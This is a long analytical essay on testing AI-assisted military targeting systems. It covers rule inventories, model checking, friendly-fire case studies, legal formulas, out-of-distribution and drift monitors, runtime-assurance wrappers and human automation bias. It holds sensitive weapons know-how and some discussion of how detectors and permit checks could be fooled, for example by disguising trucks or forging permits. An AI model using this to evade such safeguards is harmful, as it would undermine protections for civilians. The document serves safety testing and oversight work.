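No clustering method can find a group that is missing from the test pictures. If nobody had photographed a tanker in the desert, the test would not have produced the 40 errors. Someone who knows the district, such as a driver or an aid worker, could have told the testers that villages there get their water by truck.

### When nobody knows who is a civilian

Testers need to know the correct answers to measure error rates and calibration. They can usually establish whether a truck is a water tanker, but they may have no reliable record of whether its driver works for an armed group. Experts may also disagree about which jobs make someone a lawful target.

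Paired tests avoid part of this problem, since they reveal contradictions without a correct label. But someone still has to decide which features are irrelevant. A truck's surroundings don't affect whether it is a tanker, but they may help show whether it is a military objective, for example if it is parked beside a rocket launcher. A tester who required the same answer on every background would then penalise a system for using legitimate evidence.

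When expert reviewers disagree, testers can report a range. Suppose a system marks 200 people as fighters. Reviewers agree that 120 are fighters and 30 are civilians, but disagree about the other 50. Precision is then between 60% (if all 50 are civilians) and 85% (if all 50 are fighters). Reporting only the 150 agreed cases would give 80% without showing the disagreement.

The range can be much wider within a subgroup. If the system marked only 40 police officers, and all 40 are among the disputed people, its precision for police could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. To narrow that range, someone with legal authority has to decide when a police officer counts as a fighter, and investigators then have to find out which of the 40 meet that test. More pictures of police officers would not narrow it.

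## Tests for the encoded rules

Because people can read a targeting system's written rules, a test of them can begin with a list. For every default, testers write down who chose it, what setting that person had in mind and what evidence should overturn it. For some of the defaults described so far, the inventory might look like this:

| Default | Author | Setting assumed | Evidence that should overturn it |
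|---|---|---|---|
| A vehicle on the road after curfew is hostile | The brigade's staff | Civilians stay at home at night | A permit, or a patrol's report |
| A fast, descending track that does not reply is a missile | The air defence system's designers | Few friendly aircraft, all with working IFF | A late reply, or another radar's identification |
| A truck keeps its label while out of sight | The tracker's programmer | No other truck is nearby | A different size or colour when it reappears |
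| A site listed as military is still military | The managers of the target database | Somebody updates the entry when the site changes | A newer image, or an analyst's note |

An empty cell is itself a finding. When nobody can name evidence that would clear a vehicle, its driver can do nothing to change the default. A rule whose author is unknown will stay in force when the setting changes, because nobody will withdraw it.

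*Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) includes a partial list of rules for a language model that directs military devices at a checkpoint. Each rule has an identifier and a priority, so engineers can trace a decision back to it. Under ROE-10, the system defaults to defensive monitoring if intent is ambiguous. ROE-01 forbids lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent, but it does not define "confirms". Without a definition, a tester cannot determine whether the system has followed the rule.

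Testers also have to look for defaults that nobody thinks of as rules. A program that reads an empty "permit" field as "no permit" contains a presumption, even if the programmer only wanted to stop the software from crashing.

Once the list of rules is complete, software can search it for contradictions. *Composable Verification Pipelines for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of two rules assigning different default values to the same variable. Under its definition, two rules conflict if every change that activates both satisfies one and violates the other. That definition is too narrow for a targeting system. One rule might keep a truck's old label for ten seconds, while another always uses the label with the highest current score. These rules usually agree, so they don't conflict by this definition, but they disagree when one truck drives under trees and a different one comes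 out within ten seconds. A tester should therefore search for any situation in which two rules require different conclusions.

### A proof for a toy rule

A rule can pass verification and still be wrong for its setting. McCarthy (2013) writes in an MIT master's thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, that the Tornado's flight path "matched the programmed criteria" for an anti-radiation missile. The computer did what its specification required, so a mathematical proof that it would always do so would not have saved the crew.

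Formal verification means proving that a design meets its specification. One form is model checking, in which a program examines every state that a simplified model of the system can reach. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes the use of model checking to provide guarantees about the ethical choices in an autonomous aircraft's plans.

In our toy model, each radar update reports whether a track is fast or slow, whether its descent is steep or shallow, and whether it answered an IFF challenge. The software stores one label, "unknown" or "missile". That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible states. Every track starts as "unknown", and the software follows one rule:

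*If the track is fast, steep and silent, label it "missile". Otherwise, keep its present label.*

An engineer wants to prove that a track never has the label "missile" while its latest challenge has a valid reply. In the notation of temporal logic, which describes what holds over time, this is

always (reply → not missile)

The checker then works as follows:

1. The first update can bring any of eight combinations of readings. One of them produces the label "missile" and the other seven leave the track "unknown", so the checker records eight states.
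2. From each of these states, it tries all eight possible next updates. A track labelled "unknown" leads back to the same eight states. A track labelled "missile" keeps that label whatever the readings, which adds seven new states.
3. A further round adds nothing, so the search is complete with 15 states. The sixteenth, a fast, steep, silent track labelled "unknown", can never occur.
4. The checker compares all 15 states with the property and finds four that break it. It prints the shortest route to one of them: the track is fast, steep and silent, then it replies, and the label stays "missile".

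The engineer adds a line that resets the label to "unknown" after any valid reply. The checker now finds only 11 reachable states, and none of them breaks the property. This result holds for tracks of any length, which simulated flights could not guarantee, however many were run.

The corrected software would still have labelled the Tornado a missile, because the jet was fast, descending and silent, and the property allows the label "missile" for such a track. The model contains only readings, not what each track really is. The engineer can add each track's true identity and try to prove that no friendly aircraft is ever labelled "missile". The checker finds a counterexample at the first update, in which a friendly aircraft is fast, silent and descending steeply. The proof succeeds only with an extra assumption, such as "friendly aircraft always reply" or "friendly aircraft never descend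 steeply".

Both assumptions were false in Kuwait. According to McCarthy, the Tornado was making a combat landing, in which a pilot stays high until close to the airfield and then dives towards the runway. The failed proof is still useful because the engineer has to write the assumption down, and someone can then compare it with flight records.

Real systems have many more states. Ten inputs with ten levels each give 10 billion combinations for one track, and 10²⁰ for two tracks together. The Department of Defense's testing guidebook warns that formal verification can become too expensive for very large systems and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world. According to *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), ordinary test practice is enough for a system that applies simple thresholds to a few inputs, but a system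 that builds its own picture of the world from many sensors has too many states to search.

A rule layer by itself is often simple enough to check, with the classifier's score treated as a number that can take any value. A checker could prove that the truck munition never dives when the average score is below 0.85, but it could not prove that a truck with a higher score is likely to be military.

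### Contrary evidence

Evidence against a presumption also has to arrive in time, and testers have to measure that timing with real equipment. For the curfew rule, the evidence might be a radio message that a driver has a permit. Under the specification, the munition has 40 seconds between labelling a truck hostile and the last moment it can break off the attack.

| What testers do with the permit | Correct result | Fault the test can reveal |
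|---|---|---|
| Send it at once | The hostile label disappears | The software ignores permits for vehicles it has already labelled |
| Send it later and later | The munition breaks off if the permit arrives within 40 seconds | The true deadline is earlier |
| Corrupt the vehicle's number | The system rejects the message and asks for it again | The permit clears a different truck |
| Cut the radio link | The system reports that it cannot receive permits | The software treats a dead radio as proof that no permit exists |

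The delay test also measures D, the chance that existing evidence arrives in time, for use in the earlier formula for presumptions. If the label stops changing after 25 seconds, and 120 of 200 permits sent over a field radio arrive within that limit, D is 60%. If half the vehicles are hostile and a civilian has a 90% chance of having a permit, the presumption is then right 68% of the time. A designer who had assumed a D of 90% would have expected 84%.

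The F/A-18 case is a real example of corrupted evidence. According to CNA, another radar identified the aircraft as friendly, but that identification never reached the Patriot's own track. A tester could reproduce the fault by sending a correct identification with a position two kilometres off.

The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends similar tests, called failure path testing. Testers feed in invalid data, slow the network or break a database connection, and check that the software degrades gracefully. For a weapon, someone must first define what "gracefully" means. An air defence battery that holds its fire whenever its data link fails protects friendly aircraft but leaves the troops beside it exposed to missiles.

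Testers should send false evidence as well. If a forged permit clears any truck, the enemy will soon start forging permits.

### Replays, thresholds and removed rules

Replaying recorded tracks shows how often a default applies to the wrong objects. For example, if the transponder did not reply in 50 of 5,000 recorded landings by friendly aircraft, and ten of those 50 fit the missile criteria, the estimate is 20%. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 33%. Testers can get a more precise estimate by deleting the replies from all 5,000 recordings. If 1,000 of them then fit the criteria, the estimate is still 20%, but it is accurate to about one percentage point, provided the landings are independent. Multiplying that 20% by the 1% failure rate for replies shows that the system would classify one friendly landing in 500 as a missile. This calculation is valid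 only if transponders fail equally often on steep and shallow approaches.

The same recordings can show what each threshold costs. In this invented example, testers vary the minimum angle of descent:

| Minimum descent | Silent friendly landings labelled "missile" | Missiles the enemy has, caught | Missile types worldwide, caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 20% | 100% | 98% |
| 15° | 6% | 100% | 85% |
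| 25° | 1% | 98% | 60% |
| 35° | 0.1% | 55% | 30% |

A manufacturer selling to many countries might choose 5°, while a commander who knows the local enemy would probably prefer 25°. Tests that change one threshold at a time can miss dangerous combinations, such as a lower speed limit that becomes dangerous only when the descent limit is also low.

Replay results can be too pessimistic because recorded aircraft cannot react, while a real pilot might turn away after a radio warning. They will be too optimistic if the recordings come from peacetime, when pilots have no reason to make combat landings.

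To find out what a rule contributes, testers can remove it and run the same data again. Suppose they replay recordings of 1,000 vehicles at night and know which ones were hostile. With the curfew rule, the system marks 48 vehicles, of which 12 are hostile. Without the rule, it marks 14, of which 11 are hostile. The rule added 34 marks, only one of them correct. The rule's author might still defend it if that one vehicle carried a rocket launcher, but would have to argue that catching it justified 33 false marks.

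A rule may still be needed even if removing it doesn't change the test results. A ban on firing near hospitals will have no effect in a replay that includes no hospital. Two rules can also hide each other's effects. Suppose one rule treats vehicles out after curfew as hostile and another treats unlit vehicles as hostile. If the same vehicles meet both conditions in the replay, deleting either rule alone leaves the results unchanged. Removing rules in pairs can expose this overlap, and a computer can test all 190 pairs in a set of twenty rules.

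When a full system makes a mistake, testers must also find out whether the rules or their inputs were at fault. If testers cannot tell from the system's logs, they can give the rule layer the true facts in place of the sensors' output. If it still reaches the wrong conclusion, the rules are at fault, and better sensors will not correct the mistake.

### Looking for unsafe commands

All these tests start from rules that somebody has listed. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of the work of MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, starts instead from the commands that people and machines give each other. Analysts examine when each command could cause harm, even if no part has broken.

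For the truck munition, the analysts would first name the losses they want to prevent, such as civilian deaths, and the hazards that lead to them. They would then draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands whom and what information comes back. In the third step they take each command and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the command to break off a dive, the result might be:

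| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | A bus pulls up beside the truck and the dive continues |
| Somebody gives it | The munition turns away from the truck and crashes into a market |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator reacts after the munition can no longer turn |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The munition climbs for two seconds, then dives again |

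The last step is to explain how each case could arise. For example, the operator might react too late because the video is delayed by three seconds. Engineers can then shorten the delay or move the deadline for breaking off the attack.

The Department of Defense's guidebook describes a case in which experts applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews but before the flight test. They found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the test procedures. For example, some handovers between the human and the software were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to return control safely to the human might have been unsafe.

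This is good evidence that the earlier reviews had missed a lot, but it doesn't show how much STPA missed. According to the guidebook, the quality of the results varies with the analysts' expertise, and the method does not produce probabilities. Delay tests and replays can supply some of the missing numbers.

### The Tornado again

McCarthy, whom Leveson supervised, analysed the loss of the Tornado with a related method for investigating past accidents. He worked from the British accident summary and the Defense Science Board's report, so his account of why commanders acted as they did is partly inference. He examined seven levels of organisation, from the jet and the battery up to the joint headquarters in Qatar, and found inadequate controls at each.

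Some of his findings go beyond what the inquiry listed. The battalion headquarters could have told the battery by voice to narrow its missile criteria, and the crew could have typed them in by hand. Someone had knowingly allowed the battery to work without its data link to protect the troops around it from missiles. Without the link, the battery could identify friendly aircraft only by Mode 4 IFF. The voice relay was too slow for the crew to ask about a particular track in the minute they had.

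The ground crew's IFF check left out Mode 1. McCarthy also points out that the people who loaded the codes would presumably have tested the system with the same codes, which shows that the equipment works but not that the codes are right. He recommends a check by someone with an independent source for the codes.

Tests before the war could have produced several of these findings:

| Finding | Could a test have produced it? |
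|---|---|
| The missile criteria fitted a friendly landing | Yes, by replaying combat landings with the IFF replies deleted |
| The cockpit might not display an IFF power failure | Yes, by cutting the power on the ground |
| The battery had only one working means of identification | Yes, but only at the battery after it had set up in Kuwait |
| Crews trusted the computer's labels | Yes, in an exercise with false missile tracks |
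| The approach procedure ignored the Patriots' positions | Only if testers had both the air and the ground plans |
| Commanders let the battery work without its data link | No, though an STPA beforehand could have raised the question |

The first test would have required few resources, and it addresses the rule that mattered most. Anyone whose inventory included the entry "assumes few friendly aircraft" would have had a reason to run it before sending the battery to a country with many allied air bases, though the test is easier to think of after the accident.

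### The law of targeting as code

Some engineers have tried to turn the law into rules for a machine. In 2009 the American roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues demonstrated an "ethical governor", a program that sat between a simulated drone's decision software and its weapons. It held fire unless a mission rule required the attack and no prohibition applied. If both conditions were met, it searched for the weapon and aim point that would do the least collateral damage, accepting more damage for more important targets.

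In one demonstration, the governor blocked an attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral because the cemetery counted as cultural property. In another, it shifted a bomb's aim point to spare a hospital and an apartment building, although the blast could still have killed people in a taxi. Both scenarios assumed that the drone had identified the enemy correctly. If its classifier had mistaken a wedding party's cars for an enemy convoy, the rule requiring attacks on convoys would have applied to them.

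In 2022 three Dutch-based researchers proposed a hybrid. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, would let learned models predict the results of each possible attack and use written formulas for the legal tests. Every attack gets two numbers, M for the expected military advantage and H for the expected incidental harm to civilians. In simplified form, the tests are:

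- Choice of target: if two targets offer a similar M, choose the one with the lower H.
- Proportionality: an attack is lawful only if H / M is no greater than a limit, p.
- Minimising harm: among the options, choose the one with the lowest H / M.

Distinction gets much less detail. In *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) assume that their device has a module that removes attacks on unlawful targets, but they do not describe how to build it.

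Simple tests reveal faults in the formulas as printed. The full version of the first formula chooses the first option if the advantages are similar and the first does less harm, and otherwise chooses the second. Suppose attack A has an advantage of 10 and a harm of 1, and attack B has an advantage of 5 and a harm of 8. Because the advantages differ, the formula chooses whichever attack is listed second. If that is B, it chooses the attack with less advantage and more harm. A tester with no legal knowledge could find this fault by checking whether the order of the options affects the choice.

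The 2023 version corrects that fault, but its proportionality formula has another. It replaces harm with a score for civilian well-being, which falls as harm rises, and passes an attack if the military advantage is no more than p times that score. If p is 1 and the well-being score is 5, an attack with an advantage of 4 passes and one with an advantage of 6 fails, even though greater military advantage should never make an otherwise identical attack unlawful. Both papers explain the legal rules correctly, so these are probably notation errors, but a programmer who copied the formulas would reproduce the errors.

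The test for minimising harm is a deliberate choice, and a more debatable one. It divides harm by military advantage and ranks the attack with the lower ratio higher. An attack with an advantage of 4 and a harm of 2 has a ratio of 0.5, while one with an advantage of 15 and a harm of 6 has a ratio of 0.4. The formula therefore ranks the second attack higher, although it does three times as much harm, even if the first would have achieved the commander's aim. Kwik and colleagues argue correctly that the law lets commanders reject a precaution that sacrifices too much military advantage, but a lawyer would still have to decide whether this ratio expresses that rule.

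Turning a correct formula into code can introduce a hidden default. If an attack is expected to gain nothing and harm nobody, H / M is 0 / 0. In many programming languages the result is a special value for which every comparison of size is false. The line "if the ratio is at most p, lawful; otherwise unlawful" then classifies the attack as unlawful, while the line "if the ratio exceeds p, unlawful; otherwise lawful" classifies it as lawful.

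### What a test of legal code can establish

Kwik and colleagues would verify the two halves of their system separately, using statistics for the learned models and formal and legal checks for the reasoning. In *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), Zurek and colleagues report experimentally verifying a system of this kind. An experiment on the reasoning can show that the code applies its formulas correctly to the numbers it receives, but Zurek and colleagues see scoring harm and advantage as the main difficulty.

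Zurek and colleagues suggest that people could score many possible outcomes and a model could learn from the scores, but this would bring back all the problems of labels. Some comparisons are easy, since every commander would prefer five civilian deaths to ten. Others are harder. The researchers say it is unclear whether destroying a museum and its art is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside, or by how much, and reasonable commanders may disagree about whether to attack either.

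Testers can at least measure how much the uncertainty matters. If an attack has an M of 10, a p of 1 and an estimated H of 9, the program classifies it as lawful. If the estimate of H could be 3 too high or too low, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.2, and the verdict could change. A report might then state the share of cases in which the verdict stays the same across the known range of input errors.

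Testers can also compare the program's answers with lawyers' judgments. If ten military lawyers judged 20 attacks and agreed unanimously on 12, and the program matched them on 11 of those, its 92% agreement rate would cover only the easy cases, so it would not be a rate of legal compliance. For the other eight, where the lawyers disagreed, testers could check only whether some of the lawyers would defend the program's answer.

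The definition of harm also matters. Maathuis (2026) models proportionality with 54 combinations of circumstances, once counting only physical harm to people and once including psychological injury. A computer can check them all almost instantly, but the check does not determine which kind of harm the law requires an attacker to count.

Traffic law has examples of rules that are easier to encode. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes how researchers translated German rules on safe following distances and overtaking into temporal logic. Such formulas can detect a violation and also measure how far a system is from the limit. For example, a munition that must stay at least 500 metres from a hospital and passes at 520 metres has complied by 20 metres. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled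 Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos (2026) applies temporal logic to language models that assist military staff, using it for rules that depend on a combination of location, earlier events and message content.

Rules that use words such as "excessive" are harder to test. Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, names three obstacles to machines that follow the laws of war: the rules differ in kind, their words change meaning with context, and applying them can require reasoning about the whole situation. A ban on striking within 500 metres of a hospital avoids most of these problems because a person has already replaced the legal question with a distance. Testers can check that the system obeys the 500-metre limit, but a lawyer has to judge whether that limit is a valid substitute for the legal rule.

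These results apply only to the version tested. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes running rules of engagement as clauses reviewed by a legal officer, and registering the exact state of the model the officer approved. An unauthorised learning update would then lead to revocation. The paper also claims that the commander's judgement would apply to every engagement before the system acts. But the commander would have made that judgement earlier, without seeing the particular truck, so it too would be a default that stands until someone changes it. The system would detect an altered model only at its next check. If the model changed on Monday and the next check was on Friday, the munition could operate for four days with software that nobody had reviewed.

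## Monitors and human operators as safeguards

Once a targeting system is in use, a software monitor can warn that its inputs have changed, and a human operator can reject its conclusions. Either safeguard can miss a fault or block a correct conclusion, so testers have to measure how often it does each.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs, which engineers call an out-of-distribution detector, scores how strange a picture is, separately from the classifier's choice of class.

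The simplest detectors reuse the classifier's own output. A detector that flags only pictures with a low top score will miss the surveyor with the tripod, who got the same high score as the rifleman. A detector can instead use the largest raw number behind the scores. This number was 6 for the rifleman and −4 for the surveyor, so a cut-off of 0 would have caught the surveyor. The method can do worse on real data. *FARE* (2025) tested it on a radar system that recognises faces. With the cut-off set to accept 95% of familiar faces, the method also accepted about 95% of unfamiliar ones, which is no better than flagging one face in twenty at random.

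Some detectors measure how far a picture is from familiar ones. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested one on radar images of vehicles for the US Navy and Air Force. Just before their classifier assigned its scores, it reduced each image to a list of 256 numbers, and images that it treated as similar had similar lists. The detector used these lists as follows:

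1. It collected the lists for a reference set of familiar images and scaled them all to the same length.
2. For each reference image, it measured the distance to the nearest other image in the set.
3. It sorted the distances and set the threshold so that 99% of them fell below it.
4. It flagged a new image if the nearest reference image was farther away than the threshold.

The detector flagged every photograph of a household object and every image of random noise, but it did much worse on vehicles. Rainey and colleagues had trained their classifiers on simulated radar images with heavy noise added. On simulated images without the noise, the detector flagged 48% to 92%, depending on the classifier, even though the classifiers labeled 91% to 99% of the images correctly. On real radar images, the detector also missed errors. The classifiers mislabeled 8% to 24% of the images it passed as familiar.

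The most accurate of the four classifiers that Rainey and colleagues examined closely misclassified about 172 of 1,345 real images. The detector flagged 432 images, of which 96 were errors and 336 were correct, and missed the other 76 errors. Discarding every flagged image would have removed just over half of the errors and 29% of the correct answers. Flagged images were more likely to be wrong, with an error rate of 22% compared with 8% for the rest. But Rainey and colleagues conclude that an image's strangeness is a poor substitute for measuring whether the classifier still works.

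Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better engineering will not remove this weakness. A model trained to separate cats from dogs learns the features that distinguish them, so it may confidently call an aeroplane with one of those features a cat. Larger models and more data did not solve the problem in their tests. *Position* (2026) points out that uncertainty is ambiguous. A classifier may be unsure about an ordinary army truck half hidden by trees but sure about a vehicle it has never seen.

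### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also refuses more familiar ones. *Von Mises Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets* (2026) recommends plotting the two rates against each other and picking the threshold that gives an acceptable rate of false alarms. For the truck munition and the new civilian flatbed, the choice might look like this:

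| Share of familiar vehicles flagged | Needless refusals per 1,000 familiar vehicles | Flatbeds missed per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 60 |
| 5% | 50 | 30 |
| 20% | 200 | 5 |

The right choice depends on how common the flatbeds are. If one vehicle in 1,000 is a flatbed, the 5% setting raises about 50 false alarms and 0.7 correct ones per 1,000 vehicles, so about one alarm in 70 is correct. An operator who checks each alarm will soon learn to dismiss them. If the munition instead does not attack after any alarm, enemy crews can protect their trucks by making them look unusual.

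Engineers can test a detector by leaving some vehicle types out of both the training data and the reference set, then counting how many of those vehicles it flags. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) grades unknown objects by how closely they resemble known ones, because a detector that flags a camel may still fail to flag a new flatbed. The paper also counts objects that the system missed entirely. A detector that scores only the boxes it receives could not have flagged the motorcyclist beside the truck, because the software had already discarded the motorcyclist's box.

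A detector that does well in tests with new types of object may still miss new conditions such as snow. Rainey and colleagues report that most detection methods and benchmarks deal only with new types of object.

### Drift across many inputs

A drift monitor compares a batch of recent inputs or outputs with the data from testing. It can detect a change too small to make any single picture look strange.

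In testing, the vehicle detector from the section on changing inputs marked 20.6% of vehicles as military. In a batch of 500 vehicles, it should mark about 103, and chance alone would keep the number between 85 and 121 about 95% of the time. After the army withdraws, it marks about 15, and the monitor raises an alarm. A fall to 19% would give 95 marks, which is well within the range. To detect a change that small, the monitor would need a batch of about 5,000 vehicles, for which the range would be 974 to 1,086 marks and a 19% rate would give 950. With 10,000 vehicles a month on the road, collecting that batch takes two weeks.

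Engineers can compare a quantity such as brightness between the test pictures and recent ones using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30% of the test pictures but 55% of the recent ones are darker than a certain level, the gap is at least 0.25. With 500 pictures in each set, chance alone would produce a gap above about 0.09 less than 5% of the time.

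Watching only one quantity is risky because two changes can cancel out. If the army left and the detector's false alarm rate rose from 2% to about 20%, the detector would still mark 20.6% of vehicles. But watching more quantities leads to more false alarms from the monitor. Twenty daily tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will produce one a day on average.

An alarm also doesn't show whether the classifier has become less accurate, because changes that the classifier handles well, such as a new camera setting, can set it off. Hodge and colleagues therefore want developers to decide before deployment how they will respond to an alarm, including what the system does immediately and how someone assesses the damage. To test the alarm and the response together, engineers can splice snow scenes into a recorded stream and time how long the munition takes to stop attacking.

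### Familiar pictures with a new meaning

No monitor of inputs can detect the farmers' purchase of the army's old trucks if the trucks look the same and use the same roads as before. Let g(x) be 1 if the monitor flags picture x and 0 if it does not. Its alarm rate is the sum, over all possible pictures, of

P(x) × g(x)

This formula does not include Y, the truth about the vehicle, so the alarm rate stays the same as long as the pictures arrive with the same frequencies as before, even if every truck now belongs to a farmer. The same is true of a drift test, because any statistic calculated from the pictures alone will have the same distribution as before.

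To notice the change, the army needs information from outside the pictures. Suppose testers found that 90% of marked trucks of this model were military, and a patrol now stops 12 of them and finds that only two are. If the 90% were still correct, a result that low would occur in fewer than one in 100 million such samples. Twelve reliable labels are therefore more useful here than a million new pictures, but collecting them requires people to stop the trucks.

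### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance surrounds the main software with a simpler component that can limit or halt it. The Department of Defense's testing guidebook describes this component as a deterministic "wrapper", meaning it always responds to the same input in the same way. The wrapper checks the system's behaviour against limits that people have set and takes over if the system is about to cross one. This does not require knowing how the neural network inside reaches its conclusions.

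Suppose the truck munition must stay at least 500 metres from a hospital. It flies at 40 metres a second, and the wrapper checks its position every half second and needs another 0.2 seconds to take control. In those 0.7 seconds the munition can travel 28 metres. If turning away takes 60 metres and the position may be wrong by 30, the wrapper has to intervene at

500 + 28 + 60 + 30 = 618 metres

If the approved road passes 600 metres from the hospital, the wrapper will break off every flight along that stretch. Engineers could shrink the margin with faster checks or better navigation, or the commander could choose another road.

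Because a wrapper is small, engineers can often prove that its logic is correct, as they did with the toy IFF rule. They can also replace the main software with a program written to steer toward the hospital and count how often the system gets too close. These tests should include jammed satellite navigation, because a wrapper that relies on the same position signal as the main software will have the same position errors.

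The guidebook recommends runtime assurance partly because it lets testers try riskier behaviour without losing the vehicle. But it reports no failure rates for runtime assurance wrappers, and it warns that a safety boundary with many dimensions is hard to define and check in real time. Distance from a hospital is easy to measure, but it is hard to determine whether a truck is military. A simple, trusted component that could recognise military trucks reliably would make the neural network unnecessary. The wrapper can still cap the number of attacks, or halt an attack when the detector of unfamiliar inputs raises an alarm, but it won't halt the attack if the detector misses the input.

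After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army gave Patriot a mode called Weapon Safe. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) explains that in this mode the system could not engage a track until an operator explicitly consented. This protection depends on how well the operator judges the track.

### Hawley's findings on Patriot crews

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who led the Army's air defence branch, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the records of the shootdowns, interviewing people who knew the system and watching crews train.

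The team concluded that the crews had shown automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on the machine's output, but put most of the responsibility on people who had made decisions years earlier. Designers had automated every function they could and left operators to watch for mistakes, a task that people do badly when nothing happens for hours. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army had reduced both training and crew experience after the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley argues that an automated system operated by a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice.

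Hawley had described these dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that it had predicted everything that happened. Because he wrote the paper 11 years before the shootdowns, it is better evidence than an explanation devised afterwards. But the team studied only two shootdowns and had no comparison group, so it could not measure how often crews accept a wrong answer or how much of the problem came from poor displays and lack of time.

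Hawley accepts automation against large missile attacks and warns that operators can also trust a system too little. He recommends long practice on difficult cases under expert instructors. A trial of such training with an operational Patriot unit went well, but the Army bought more training equipment without reorganising the training itself. It also kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient.

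### Experiments on people who review AI advice

Recent experiments have produced different results on how readily people accept a machine's mistakes, partly because they measure different things. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Each cadet had 7 or 10 seconds to answer, then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change the answer. The comparison group was 702 university-educated young people from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

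When the AI's advice was wrong and the aircraft's features were visible, cadets switched to the wrong answer in about 8% of cases and civilians in about 18%, according to the researchers' statistical model. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. That is sensible if the description is accurate, but a misleading test report can also weaken the human check. Cadets and civilians rejected correct advice about equally often. The researchers counted anyone who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice, so these rejections may reflect self-confidence as well as distrust.

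*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, found more distrust than trust of the machine. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a close replica of a real targeting tool and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), by Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the machine, especially if many civilians might die. The difference disappeared when participants saw more detailed information.

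This is the most realistic of the experiments, and it counts against the idea that soldiers simply defer to machines. But it compares approval of AI recommendations with approval of human ones, so soldiers could trust the AI less and still approve most of its mistakes. This would happen if, for example, they approved 70% of wrong targets from an analyst and 60% of wrong targets from an AI.

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) showed 295 people 80 faces and asked which were real and which were computer-generated. Each face came with guidance, which was deliberately wrong for half of them. On average, people who believed the guidance came from an AI agreed with it on 17.9 of the 40 faces where it was wrong, compared with 16.7 for those who believed it came from humans, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

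The bad guidance added about five of those 17.9 errors. In an earlier study, people without guidance were right about 67% of the time, so they would have got roughly 13 of the 40 wrong anyway. Good guidance prevented about four errors on the other 40 faces, and overall accuracy stayed close to the unaided level.

Experts can be far more suggestible than the cadets were. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The cadets may have been less suggestible because they had to commit to an answer before they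 saw the advice. A targeting system could require the same of its reviewers, though reviews would take somewhat longer.

Human operators may find it easier to resist bad advice to attack than bad advice to hold fire. In two experiments described in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, people chose whether to kill in a simulation and then received random advice from a robot. Their accuracy fell by about 20%, but they were less willing to reverse a decision that someone was a civilian than one that someone was an enemy.

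A more accurate system can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more of these mistakes with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose engineers cut a system's error rate from 10% to 2%, and reviewers respond by catching 40% of the errors instead of 80%. The share of all recommendations that are uncaught errors falls only from 2% to 1.2%.

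### Context and shared presumptions

The argument for human review is that people know things the system does not. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false. Petrov later said he doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles. A reviewer in the truck example might know that it is harvest time, or recognise a village's water tanker.

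Context can also mislead operators. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Petrov's reasoning rested on an assumption about how a war would begin, which happened to be right.

Reviewers may share the assumptions built into the system. An officer who believes that only fighters drive at night will approve the curfew rule's mistakes, no matter how much time he has to review them. Reviewers may have learned some of these assumptions from the system itself. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors when they later worked without it. Operators who pick up a bias this way may pass it to the next model if they label its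 training data.

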